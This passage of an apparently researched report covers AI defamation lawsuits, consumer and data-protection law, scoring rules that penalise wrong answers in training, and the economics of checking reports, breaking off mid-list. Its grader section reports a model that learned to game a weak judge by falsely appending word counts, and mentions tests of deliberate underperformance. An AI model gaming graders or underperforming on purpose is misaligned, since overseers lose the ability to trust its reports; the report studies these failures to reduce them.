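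Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost an early case against OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that the court ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist admitted that he hadn't trusted the claim and had quickly found it to be untrue. In Sobel's terms, the statement was false but deceived nobody. The court also found that Walters had failed to prove actual malice, according to techyes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now*.

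Google has since based defences on the same point. It told the Delaware court that the activist Robby Starbuck "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*, 2025). In a case the author James Keene brought in Illinois, it argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from reading AI Overviews as statements of fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

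If courts accept that argument in general, the easiest way to avoid liability will be to add a line of small print. A disclaimer reduces deception if it makes people discount what they read. An experiment like the one above could test whether it does by showing people the same answer with and without the disclaimer. The evidence that people rarely open an overview's sources suggests that many of them don't much discount what it says.

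The Munich Regional Court took a stricter view in 2026. Google's AI overviews had confused two local publishers with other companies and linked them to scams and subscription traps. Google replied that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. The court still held Google directly responsible, because an overview consists of newly written statements rather than a list of what others have published. Its temporary injunction requires Google to stop making the false claims about these two publishers. The ruling is preliminary (UTS, 2026), and Google is contesting it, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

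Other plaintiffs have clearer evidence that people believed the claims:

- Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, asked customers why they were cancelling contracts. Bensinger reports that they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it.
- A First Nation in Canada cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading an overview that called him a convicted sex offender. It later apologised to him, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.
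- A Utah man named Murray says that he lost clients and faces possible bankruptcy over invented sex-crime allegations. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) quotes his complaint and points out that such plaintiffs usually accuse the AI of inventing the claim, not of repeating somebody else's.

In these cases, the plaintiff learned of the false answer because somebody acted on it and told the plaintiff why. Many victims probably never find out, since a chatbot shows its answer to one person and may answer differently the next time.

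### Notice and actual malice

A company can hardly know in advance that its model will invent a particular crime, so plaintiffs who need to prove knowledge usually point to their earlier complaints. Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape and a shooting. Adams took Starbuck's allegations as true for the purposes of the motion.

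On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit, but the ruling did not settle whether Google is liable. At this stage Delaware requires only that a claim could conceivably succeed, and Google had agreed to assume for now that AI output can be defamatory. Adams also left open Starbuck's theory that Google had engineered a political bias into its model. Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot itself, and Adams thought it premature to rule out that the AI could examine its own programming (Claims Journal, 2026). The chatbot's statements would be weak evidence at trial, because a model that invents criminal convictions could also invent claims about its own bias.

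Keene's case is at a similar stage. According to an overview, he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, but he had actually served 17 months for an offence involving marijuana. On 14 September 2026 the court accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others and let him amend his complaint, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he amended it on 14 October, alleging that the false claims had continued into late September, long after he told Google about them. Google had not yet responded.

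According to techyes, Starbuck is seeking $15 million. Keene is seeking at least $250 million and MacIsaac at least C$1.5 million. But when Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. He had settled an earlier suit against Meta on undisclosed terms.

Section 230, a US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, the speakers argue that it doesn't cover text that an AI generates. If they are right, the main obstacle for public figures is proving actual malice, and a well-documented complaint is the most practical way to overcome it.

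For the company, this works like a duty to respond to complaints. A false statement about a public figure carries little legal risk until someone complains, but each repetition after that strengthens the case against the company. Blocking answers about one name is easy, so a company can cut most of its legal risk without making its model more accurate about anyone else.

### Consumer, election and data-protection law

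Consumer law comes closest to penalizing those who cause false beliefs. Under the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidelines, as Sobel describes them, a practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers who act reasonably and materially affects them. Leaving out information can be enough, even if no statement is false. By this test, the FTC could pursue a shopping assistant that hides a commission.

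Sobel points out that "reasonably" could describe somebody who takes statements literally or somebody who discounts them correctly. A constant exaggeration would deceive the first person but not the second, so a regulator that wants to protect credulous users has to specify which one it means.

A customer can also sue the firm that deployed the chatbot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He had to show that he reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result, so the award depended on his mistaken belief and its consequences. Holding firms liable for their chatbots' errors gives them a reason to test the chatbots.

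Compensation of this size does little to deter unless most victims claim it. If 1 in 50 misled passengers went to a tribunal, the airline would pay an average of about C$16 per misled passenger, which may be less than it saves or earns by leaving the answer uncorrected.

Election law, by contrast, tends to penalise the words themselves. The British provision on false statements about candidates, which Vaccari quotes, doesn't require that any voter believed them. But the statement must be made for the purpose of affecting the candidate's election, and an AI company whose model invents a scandal by mistake has no such purpose. The provision can apply to a company's directors as well as the speaker. It covers only a candidate's "personal character or conduct", so an assistant could misstate a candidate's tax policy without breaching it. Widening the provision to policies would require courts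 to settle disputes about what a manifesto means, and the politicians who would write the new rule have an interest in how strict it is.

European Union data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not anyone believed a false version. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large AI company, that maximum far exceeds the sums in the defamation suits. The law covers only information about identifiable people, so neither Wolf River Electric nor a shopper who bought the wrong dishwasher could have used it.

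### The expected cost per false report

By a rough calculation, these rules would cost Google little per false answer. Engadget cites a study that found errors in about 9 percent of AI Overviews, and Google's figure of 2 billion users a month. If each user read only one overview a month, users would read about 2.2 billion false ones a year. Starbuck, Keene and MacIsaac together claim about $266 million. If Google paid that full amount every year, it would pay about 12 cents per false overview. Other suits would add to that, but even ten times as much would be only about $1.23.

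The true figure is almost certainly far lower, since people read more than one overview a month and courts rarely award everything a plaintiff asks for. In the dishwasher example, the company earns $40 from each sale it brings about, so an expected cost of 12 cents would not change that decision.

The risk is uneven, which an average doesn't show. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google calls this number unreliable, and there is good reason to agree, since it came from the AI itself. If it were right, $15 million would be $5.27 per user, or an expected cost of 53 cents if Google had a one-in-ten chance of losing. The expected cost could be high enough to change a company's behaviour when a falsehood is about a named person who has already complained, but it is close to zero for most other falsehoods.

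The table roughly assesses which rules could apply to different false answers. "Election law" means the British provision, and "data protection" means the EU's rules.

| False answer | Defamation | Consumer law | Election law | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person has a criminal record | Yes | No | Only for a candidate, with the purpose of affecting the result | Yes |
| A named firm cheats its customers | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
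| The sponsored dishwasher lasts longer | No | Yes, if it affects purchases | No | No |
| A party plans to cut pensions | Rarely | No | No | No |
| The deadline for a mail ballot is a week later | No | No | No | No |
| A chemical is harmless | No | Only if somebody is selling it | No | No |

The falsehoods in the last three rows can do more total harm than a slander against one person, because they affect everybody who votes or is exposed to the chemical. But the harm is spread thinly, so no single victim has lost enough to make a lawsuit worth the cost. Often nobody can show that they were a victim at all. For example, a voter who misunderstood a pension plan can't prove how they would otherwise have voted.

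Defamation law also treats praise and criticism differently. If an assistant falsely says that dishwasher B catches fire, B's maker has a strong reason to sue, but a false claim that dishwasher A lasts for twenty years directly harms only shoppers, who may never find out. A company that wants to sell A therefore has a legal reason to exaggerate A's strengths instead of inventing faults in B. The law may also lead companies to make their assistants vague about true bad news, since even an accurate report of a firm's misconduct can bring a lawsuit, and omitting the misconduct almost never does.

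To close these gaps, a public body would need the power to act without an identifiable victim. It could sample an assistant's answers about products, policies and risks, and charge the company for those that are false or mislead test readers. If it checked one answer in 100,000, a charge of $100,000 for each false answer it found would cost the company an average of $1 per false answer given.

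## Scoring wrong answers in training and testing

A developer can penalise false answers while training the model, instead of waiting for fines or lawsuits. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer often has the right answers on file, so it can detect far more false answers than a court or regulator could. Most of these false answers are honest errors, and the penalty is meant to stop the model from answering when it is likely to be wrong.

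### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this marking, a student or a model should always guess, however unsure, because a guess might earn the point and there is no penalty for being wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

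"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests of language models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its marking guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so the marking can favour models that guess even if nobody trains on the tests.

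*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of this work, shows how much a developer can lose by reducing errors. The researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four models, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the scores the researchers published with and without a penalty.

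| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 30 points fewer wrong answers and only 7 points fewer right ones. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but every one of these models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

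### The loss that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the developer wants answers only above a confidence of t, it therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 75 percent the loss is 3, and for 90 percent it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the first case, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

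| Chance of being right | Average score with a loss of 3 | Average score with a loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. In their experiment, stating a loss of 1 point for a wrong answer raised GPT-5's score under that rule from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at losses of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher, so the models evidently overestimated how often they were right. Instructions alone probably won't fix that. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, so a company that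 relies on this method has to choose one and write it into the assistant's instructions.

The formula assumes that nothing else rewards an answer. If the developer also trains on users' ratings, and users give any confident answer the equivalent of 1 extra point, a loss of 3 produces a threshold of 50 percent instead of 75. The developer would have to raise the loss to 7 to restore the 75 percent threshold.

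### The cost of silence

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with this kind of three-way score, suggests a loss of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a loss of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99 percent sure. If it was 95 percent sure that a user's symptoms were an emergency, it would score best by saying that it didn't know.

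High losses for errors are a mistake here because silence is scored as harmless. Suppose a user asks about a cleaning product, and the model puts the chance that its fumes are dangerous at 30 percent. A needless warning costs the user $20, the price of a different product. If the fumes are dangerous, failing to warn the user costs them $180 on average. The expected cost is then $14 with a warning and $54 without one. The user is better off with a warning whenever the chance of danger is above 20/(20 + 180), or 10 percent. A model that warns only when that chance is at least 75 percent would withhold every useful warning between 10 and 75 percent.

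To prevent this, the developer can deduct M points when the model stays silent about a product that turns out to be dangerous. If a correct warning still earns 1 point and a false alarm still loses L, the model should warn when the chance of danger is above

L/(1 + L + M).

With L at 3, M has to be 26 to lower the threshold to 10 percent. A flat penalty for every "I don't know" would be a poor substitute because it lowers the threshold on all questions. If L is 3, a flat penalty of 1 lowers it to 50 percent, so the model would go back to guessing birthdays that it has a 60 percent chance of getting right.

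The penalty for silence therefore requires a grader who, as with any omission, knows what the answer should have contained and what information the model had. A developer can arrange both in training by putting the hazard into the documents it gives the model. The developer should also include many harmless products, or the model may learn to warn about everything. The grader also needs a checklist of facts that a full answer must mention. Otherwise, an answer that correctly describes the product's price and smell but leaves out the fumes would get full marks.

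### Scoring stated probabilities

The model could also say that there is a 30 percent chance of danger and let the user decide. To train it to give such numbers honestly, the developer needs a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring forecasts that earns a forecaster the best average for stating what it believes.

The standard example is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the product is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. A model that believes 30 percent and says so loses 0.21 on average. It would lose 0.25 by saying 50 percent and 0.30 by saying zero. Small changes to the rule can remove this incentive to be honest. If the loss were the absolute difference instead of the square, the same model would lose 0.42 on average by saying 30 percent and 0.30 by saying zero, so it would learn to say that the product was safe.

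A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 30 percent of all products are dangerous, a model that gives each one a 30 percent chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A model that assigns 100 percent to every dangerous product and 0 percent to every safe one would also pass a test of calibration alone. The squared rule distinguishes the two, because the first model loses an average of 0.21 per product and the second loses nothing.

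### Calibrated reports that withhold the facts

A company that does have a conflict of interest can exploit this difference. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) analyse a platform that is penalised only when its stated probabilities don't match the true frequencies. They have in mind shopping and property sites, whose algorithms customers can't inspect. Users can't inspect an AI assistant's algorithms either, but the results were not derived for language models. One of their examples is the US property site Redfin, which called a home "hot" if it had at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1 percent had an accepted offer within that time.

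The company in the earlier example has 100 products, 30 of them good, and its buyers want a product only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The company tells buyers that each of 60 products has a 50 percent chance of being good, and that the other 40 are bad. The 60 include all 30 good products, so both statements are accurate and the company incurs no penalty, however severe the penalty for inaccuracy is. Buyers can believe every statement, but they still buy 30 bad products, just as they did when the company could fix its reporting rule in advance.

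The penalty stops the company from putting too many bad products under a label. If the company put 70 products under the 50 percent label, it would be promising 35 good ones and delivering 30. Each extra bad product brings one more sale and leaves the company half a good product short of its promise. Adding bad products therefore stops being profitable once the penalty for each missing good product is as much as the company earns from two sales. The table shows the equilibrium that is best for the company.

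| Penalty per missing good product | Products bought | Correct decisions by buyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Profit on one sale | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Profit on two sales or more | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

In the middle row, buyers purchase only half of what the company recommends, because the company would apply the label too loosely if they bought more. A stricter penalty makes the company more credible, so it sells more, but the buyers decide no better than if they had heard nothing. Raising the lying costs discussed earlier leads towards full revelation, because in that setting the company has to name a state and is penalized unless it names the true one. Here it can avoid the penalty with a vague statement that is true on average.

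Guo and Shmaya show that when products differ in more than one way, a platform facing weak penalties may make more extreme claims, because misusing an extreme claim produces a larger and more visible mismatch. They give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel fewer than 1 percent of bookings. A guest whose superhost cancels has good reason to be suspicious if another guest recently had the same experience.

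A regulator who wants the company to reveal which products are good has to penalize vagueness as well as miscalibration, and the squared rule does both. Under that rule, calling a bad product "50 percent" gives a loss of 0.25. If the regulator charges more than the profit on four sales for each full point of loss, the company can no longer profit from that report, even if buyers believe every number. The company then does best to report 100 percent for the good products and zero for the bad ones. But someone has to find out how each product turned out, including those nobody bought. The rule also penalizes an honest company that doesn't know which products are good, which may be unfair but gives it a reason to find out.

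### Training with three kinds of score

In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models with separate scores for right, wrong and withheld answers. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two schemes. The first gave 1 for a right answer and -1 for everything else, while the second gave 0 for an expression of uncertainty. The training method compares each answer's score with the average for the same question, so only the second scheme favored "I don't know" over an invented answer. Under that scheme, the share of abstentions rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another, which suggests that the model was not simply learning to refuse.

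*KARL* (2026) reports a worse result from the same three scores, with models falling into an "abstention trap" early in training. Suppose a model initially gets a question right 30 percent of the time. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, answering scores −0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. Once all its attempts at a question are "I don't know", they all score 0, and training has no differences in score to learn from. The model then stops attempting questions it could have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with the same kind of collapse. *KARL* proposes a reward that takes account of what the model knows. Starting with a small loss and raising it later might also help, since with a loss of 0.25 the same model would average 0.125 by answering.

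*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and gave an admission of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. After training, it abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5 percent of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms.

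According to the threshold formula, this reward should have made the model abstain whenever it was less than certain, but it still answered almost half of the PopQA questions. According to the paper, keeping the answers it was confident in let the model raise its reward with the least change to its behaviour. So the formula shows which way a penalty pushes a model, but a developer who wants a threshold of 75 percent has to measure the threshold that training actually produced. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which used maths and other problems, also found that changing the reward for abstaining moves a model along a trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

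All these experiments used questions with a known answer. They measured how often a model declines to answer, not how often it leaves a warning out of an otherwise helpful reply. Such omissions are the side effect that matters most for advice about products and risks, and they could be more common or less common than these figures suggest.

### Current scores on tests that penalise errors

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Refusals count as zero, so a wrong answer scores one point less than a refusal. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

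Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, so Carbon's lead comes from making fewer errors. The published figures are enough to estimate what each model would score under other losses if it gave the same answers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Score with no loss for errors | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a loss of 1 | 54 | 46 |
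| Score with a loss of 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a loss of 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 might well abstain more often if it were told that each error would lose it 9 points, so the last two rows are not a forecast, but they show that the choice of loss function can determine which model looks best. Anyone choosing an assistant for medical questions should not rely on a ranking that treats an error as no worse than the loss of one right answer.

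Scores on the first version of the test rose quickly. When it launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis reported that by spring 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33, and that GPT-5.5 came third with 20 although it had the highest accuracy. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

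Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get right. This number is easy to misread because a model can lower it by declining to answer. On the first version, the lowest rate was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the top scorers and presumably declined almost everything it didn't know. A company could advertise a rate like that for an assistant that hardly ever answers.

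### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model in training learns to give whatever answers its grader scores well. When the grader makes mistakes, those answers can be untrue. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade four of the ten tests they reviewed, and that these graders may mark a confident bluff as correct.

A grader that accepts even a moderate share of wrong answers as right removes much of the penalty's effect. With a loss of 3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent confident. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, that threshold drops to 50 percent, and if it accepts three-quarters, the model should always guess. The developer could raise the loss, but that would also increase the reward for fooling the grader.

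*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model on writing tasks with a set number of words per sentence, deliberately using a weak model as the judge. The judge counted badly, and the trained model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. The judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on.

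The researchers had also trained the model to produce a second output, a *confession*, in which it lists what the user asked for and reports whether its answer complied. The same weak judge scored the confessions only for honesty, and an admission didn't reduce the score for the original answer. The confessions' accuracy rose throughout training and ended near 100 percent.

Barak and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each job is. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader does best by cheating. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check a fault that has been pointed out. Honesty is then the better choice as long as the judge accepts a true confession more often than a false one. If this is right, developers should ask graders narrow, easily verified questions, which even a weak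 grader can answer.

In tests unlike the training tasks, the trained model was generally more likely to admit that bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. But it seemed to get worse in a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly in borderline cases where it admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Models also confess less reliably when they were confused than when they broke a rule on purpose, so confessions should be better at exposing lies than at exposing honest errors.

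A confession also doesn't deter the false answer, because the model keeps the points that answer earned. It makes the developer more likely to detect the false answer, but users benefit only if the developer shows them the confession or corrects the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether confessions would stay honest if the developer deducted points for what the model confessed.

Word counts are also an easy case because the judge can check them in the text itself. If an assistant says that a dishwasher lasts for twenty years, a judge that sees only the answer can't tell whether that is true, however narrow the question. It needs outside evidence, such as repair records or test results.

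## Checking reports against evidence

A fine, a refund or a lost point in training changes behaviour only if somebody checks the report against the facts. Nobody checks most reports, because checking takes time and money. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the false reports that nobody catches.

### The deterrence condition

A company that weighs its gain against the expected penalty will report truthfully if

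detection probability × penalty ≥ gain.

If a false dishwasher recommendation earns $40 and has a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least $800, or 20 times the gain.

The penalty can be slightly smaller if detection also cancels the gain, as when the shopper gets a refund. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, give the condition for this case. Leaving out the cost of writing the report, it is

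p(V + L) ≥ V,

where p is the detection probability, V the gain and L the penalty. At 5 percent, L has to be 19 times the gain instead of 20.

Checks also make mistakes. A *false alarm* is a check that flags a true report as false. If a check flags false reports with probability d and true ones with probability f, lying raises the company's chance of a penalty only from f to d. The condition becomes

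(d − f) × penalty ≥ gain.

| False reports flagged | True reports flagged | Penalty needed for a $40 gain | Average penalty per true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $800 | $0 |
| 5% | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| 5% | 4% | $4,000 | $160 |
| 85.8% | 80.5% | $755 | $608 |

The last row uses the error rates of a real detector. MSUToday (2025) describes a study in which AI judged from recordings whether people were lying. It correctly identified 85.8 percent of the lies but only 19.5 percent of the truths, so it judged about four in five honest statements to be lies. Fines based on its verdicts would deter lying about as well as fines based on a check that caught 1 false report in 19 and never flagged a true one. If the fines were large enough to deter lying, an honest company would pay an average of 15 times the gain from a false report per report, and would probably stop answering. The study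 concerned human speakers, and the AI did better in some other settings, but anyone buying a detector should ask for both error rates.

Even a fairly good check produces mostly false alarms when false reports are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are false, and a check flags 80 percent of the false ones and 5 percent of the true ones. It flags 16 false answers and 49 true ones. If people then review the 65 flagged answers and clear nine in ten of the true ones, about 5 true answers stay flagged. Penalties therefore make sense only after that review.

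A detector that flags readily can still be useful if a flag only warns the audience. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) compares detectors that catch many lies but raise more false alarms with detectors that catch fewer lies and raise fewer false alarms. In equilibrium, the sender's messages match the truth more often with the first kind. If flags lead to fines, the second kind has the advantage that honest companies pay less.

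### Choosing what to check

Suppose a regulator can fine a company $2,000 for a false answer, and a check always reveals whether an answer is true. The company's AI assistant gives 10,000 product recommendations. A false recommendation could earn the company $40 in 1,000 of these cases and $4 in the other 9,000. To deter false answers, the regulator must check 2 percent of the first group and 0.2 percent of the second, or 38 answers in total. If it checked all answers at the same rate, it would need 200 checks.

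If the regulator can make only 20 checks, it should use them all on the $40 recommendations. Splitting them equally between the groups would leave lying profitable in both. The company must also be unable to predict which answers the regulator will check. Where the company gains nothing from a falsehood, as with a wrong ballot deadline, the regulator should choose which answers to check by how much harm an error could do, because the purpose of these checks is to find and correct errors.

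If reading the sources takes $5 worth of a shopper's time and avoiding a bad purchase saves $100, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 percent of the claims are false. Once false claims become rarer than that, sensible shoppers stop checking and lying becomes profitable again. Few users open the sources in any case. A regulator can promise to keep checking at a fixed rate even after it stops finding false reports, so an audit that turns up few of them may be working well.

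*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) studies an audience that has to pay for each inspection. In the equilibrium that is best for the audience, senders with the best products make precise, true claims, and senders with the worst products imitate them. The audience inspects these claims at random. Senders in between make vague claims that the audience doesn't inspect. This suggests checking a claim that a dishwasher lasts exactly twenty years before checking a claim that it is a decent mid-range model.

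### When a weak detector helps nobody

Some checks carry no penalty and only tell the audience that a statement is false, as a fact-checking label does. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows that such a check can leave the audience as poorly informed as before while the sender lies more. In the paper's model, the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance and wants the same decision whatever the facts are.

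For example, without detection, the company with 30 good and 70 bad products recommends all the good ones and 30 bad ones. It can't recommend more bad ones because buyers want at least even odds that a recommended product is good.

Now suppose a label exposes a quarter of the lies. If the company kept to its rule, the label would expose 7.5 of the 30 bad recommendations on average, leaving mostly good ones that buyers would be more than willing to follow. The company can take advantage of this by recommending 40 bad products instead of 30. The label then exposes 10 and 30 get through, so buyers again purchase 30 good and 30 bad products.

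| Lies exposed | Bad products recommended | Bad products exposed | Products bought | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 60 | 70 of 100 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 60 | 70 of 100 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 60 | 70 of 100 |
| 57% | 70 | 40 | 60 | 70 of 100 |
| 80% | 67 | 53 | 47 | 83 of 100 |
| 100% | any number | all | 30 | 100 of 100 |

At 57 percent the company already recommends every bad product and has no further lies to add, so better detection starts to help buyers. In general, the threshold is

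1 − μ(1 − t)/(t(1 − μ)),

where μ is the share of good products and t is the chance of being good that buyers require. It is higher when good products are rarer, which means that weak detection is least useful in the worst markets.

Above the threshold, the company also starts calling some good products bad, and at 80 percent it does this with 17 of the 30. If the label reveals the lie, buyers learn that the product is good and buy it. If it doesn't, buyers still can't be sure that a product described as bad is bad, so the company can also sell a few of the products it calls bad. An auditor who only counted false statements would find more than with no detection, even though buyers are making better decisions.

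Min and Ederer find that a small rate of false alarms reduces the company's sales without improving buyers' decisions. Vague statements are worse for the buyers. If the company is allowed to say that a product "could be good or bad", no detector can flag the statement, and the company can sell 60 products however accurate the detector is. An AI assistant can easily produce such statements, for example by calling a machine a strong choice for many households.

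A fine changes the result because a company caught lying in this model otherwise loses only the sale. At a detection rate of 25 percent, recommending a bad product leads to a sale three times in four and a fine once in four, so a fine of more than three times the profit on a sale would make these lies unprofitable. The company would then recommend only the good products, and buyers would be right every time. A regulator with a weak detector should therefore penalize companies it catches lying instead of relying on warnings.

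### When a weak detector is enough

The company in that example can commit to its rule, but today's assistants mostly can't commit to one. Min and Ederer also consider a company whose announced rule applies only some of the time. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the company can cancel out the detector only if the rule applies at least 43 percent of the time. If it applies less often, better detection helps both sides, at least in the equilibrium the company prefers. But as detection improves further, the company may regain the ability to persuade, and buyers' decisions can suddenly get worse again.

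When the reporter makes no commitment about how it will report, its reports are cheap talk with some chance that lies are exposed. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas analysed this case in a 2018 working paper. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas found that detection reduces lying, but had to assume how the audience interprets unexpected messages to single out one equilibrium.

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, gets a stronger result for an intermediary whose interests partly match the audience's. He uses the Crawford–Sobel game, in which the intermediary wants a decision higher than the true state by its bias b. If the audience can't detect lies, the intermediary reveals only a rough interval containing the true state. If the audience has even a small chance of detecting a lie, an equilibrium can exist in which the intermediary always tells the truth.

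Suppose b is 0.04 and the state is 0.50. If the intermediary tells the truth, the audience chooses 0.50, which is 0.04 lower than the intermediary wants and gives it a squared loss of 0.0016. If it claims 0.54 and the audience believes it, the intermediary gets exactly the decision it wants. If the audience notices the lie, it assumes the worst and chooses 0, which gives the intermediary a loss of 0.29. With a 1 percent chance of being caught, the average loss from lying is 0.0029, so the intermediary does better by telling the truth.

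For claims below 0.5, the audience's reaction to a detected lie is to choose 1. In both cases it picks a decision far from the claim, which hurts an intermediary that wanted only a small exaggeration. The proof gives the range of detection probabilities for which this works:

| Bias b | Lowest detection probability | Highest, apart from certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 6.1% | 97.4% |
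| 0.20 | 20% | 87% |

Full revelation is impossible above a bias of 0.25 unless detection is certain. The upper limit in the table exists because, when detection is almost certain, an intermediary can deliberately tell an obvious lie, knowing how the audience will react, and may like that reaction. If the intermediary can also make vague statements, full revelation is possible at every sufficiently high detection probability.

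These results assume that the audience reacts drastically to a single detected lie and that the company dislikes extreme decisions. But a shopper who catches an assistant misquoting a price is unlikely to conclude that the machine is the worst on the market, and a company that earns a commission just wants the sale. The example with 100 products is probably the better guide to product recommendations.

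### Language models under limited checking

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models in a game called MixTalk, in which one model, the sender, makes claims to another, the receiver, which can check only some of them. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver has a tool that can check only half of these facts.

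1. The sender decides which facts to state and what scores to claim. It pays a small cost for each claim and adds a short persuasive statement.
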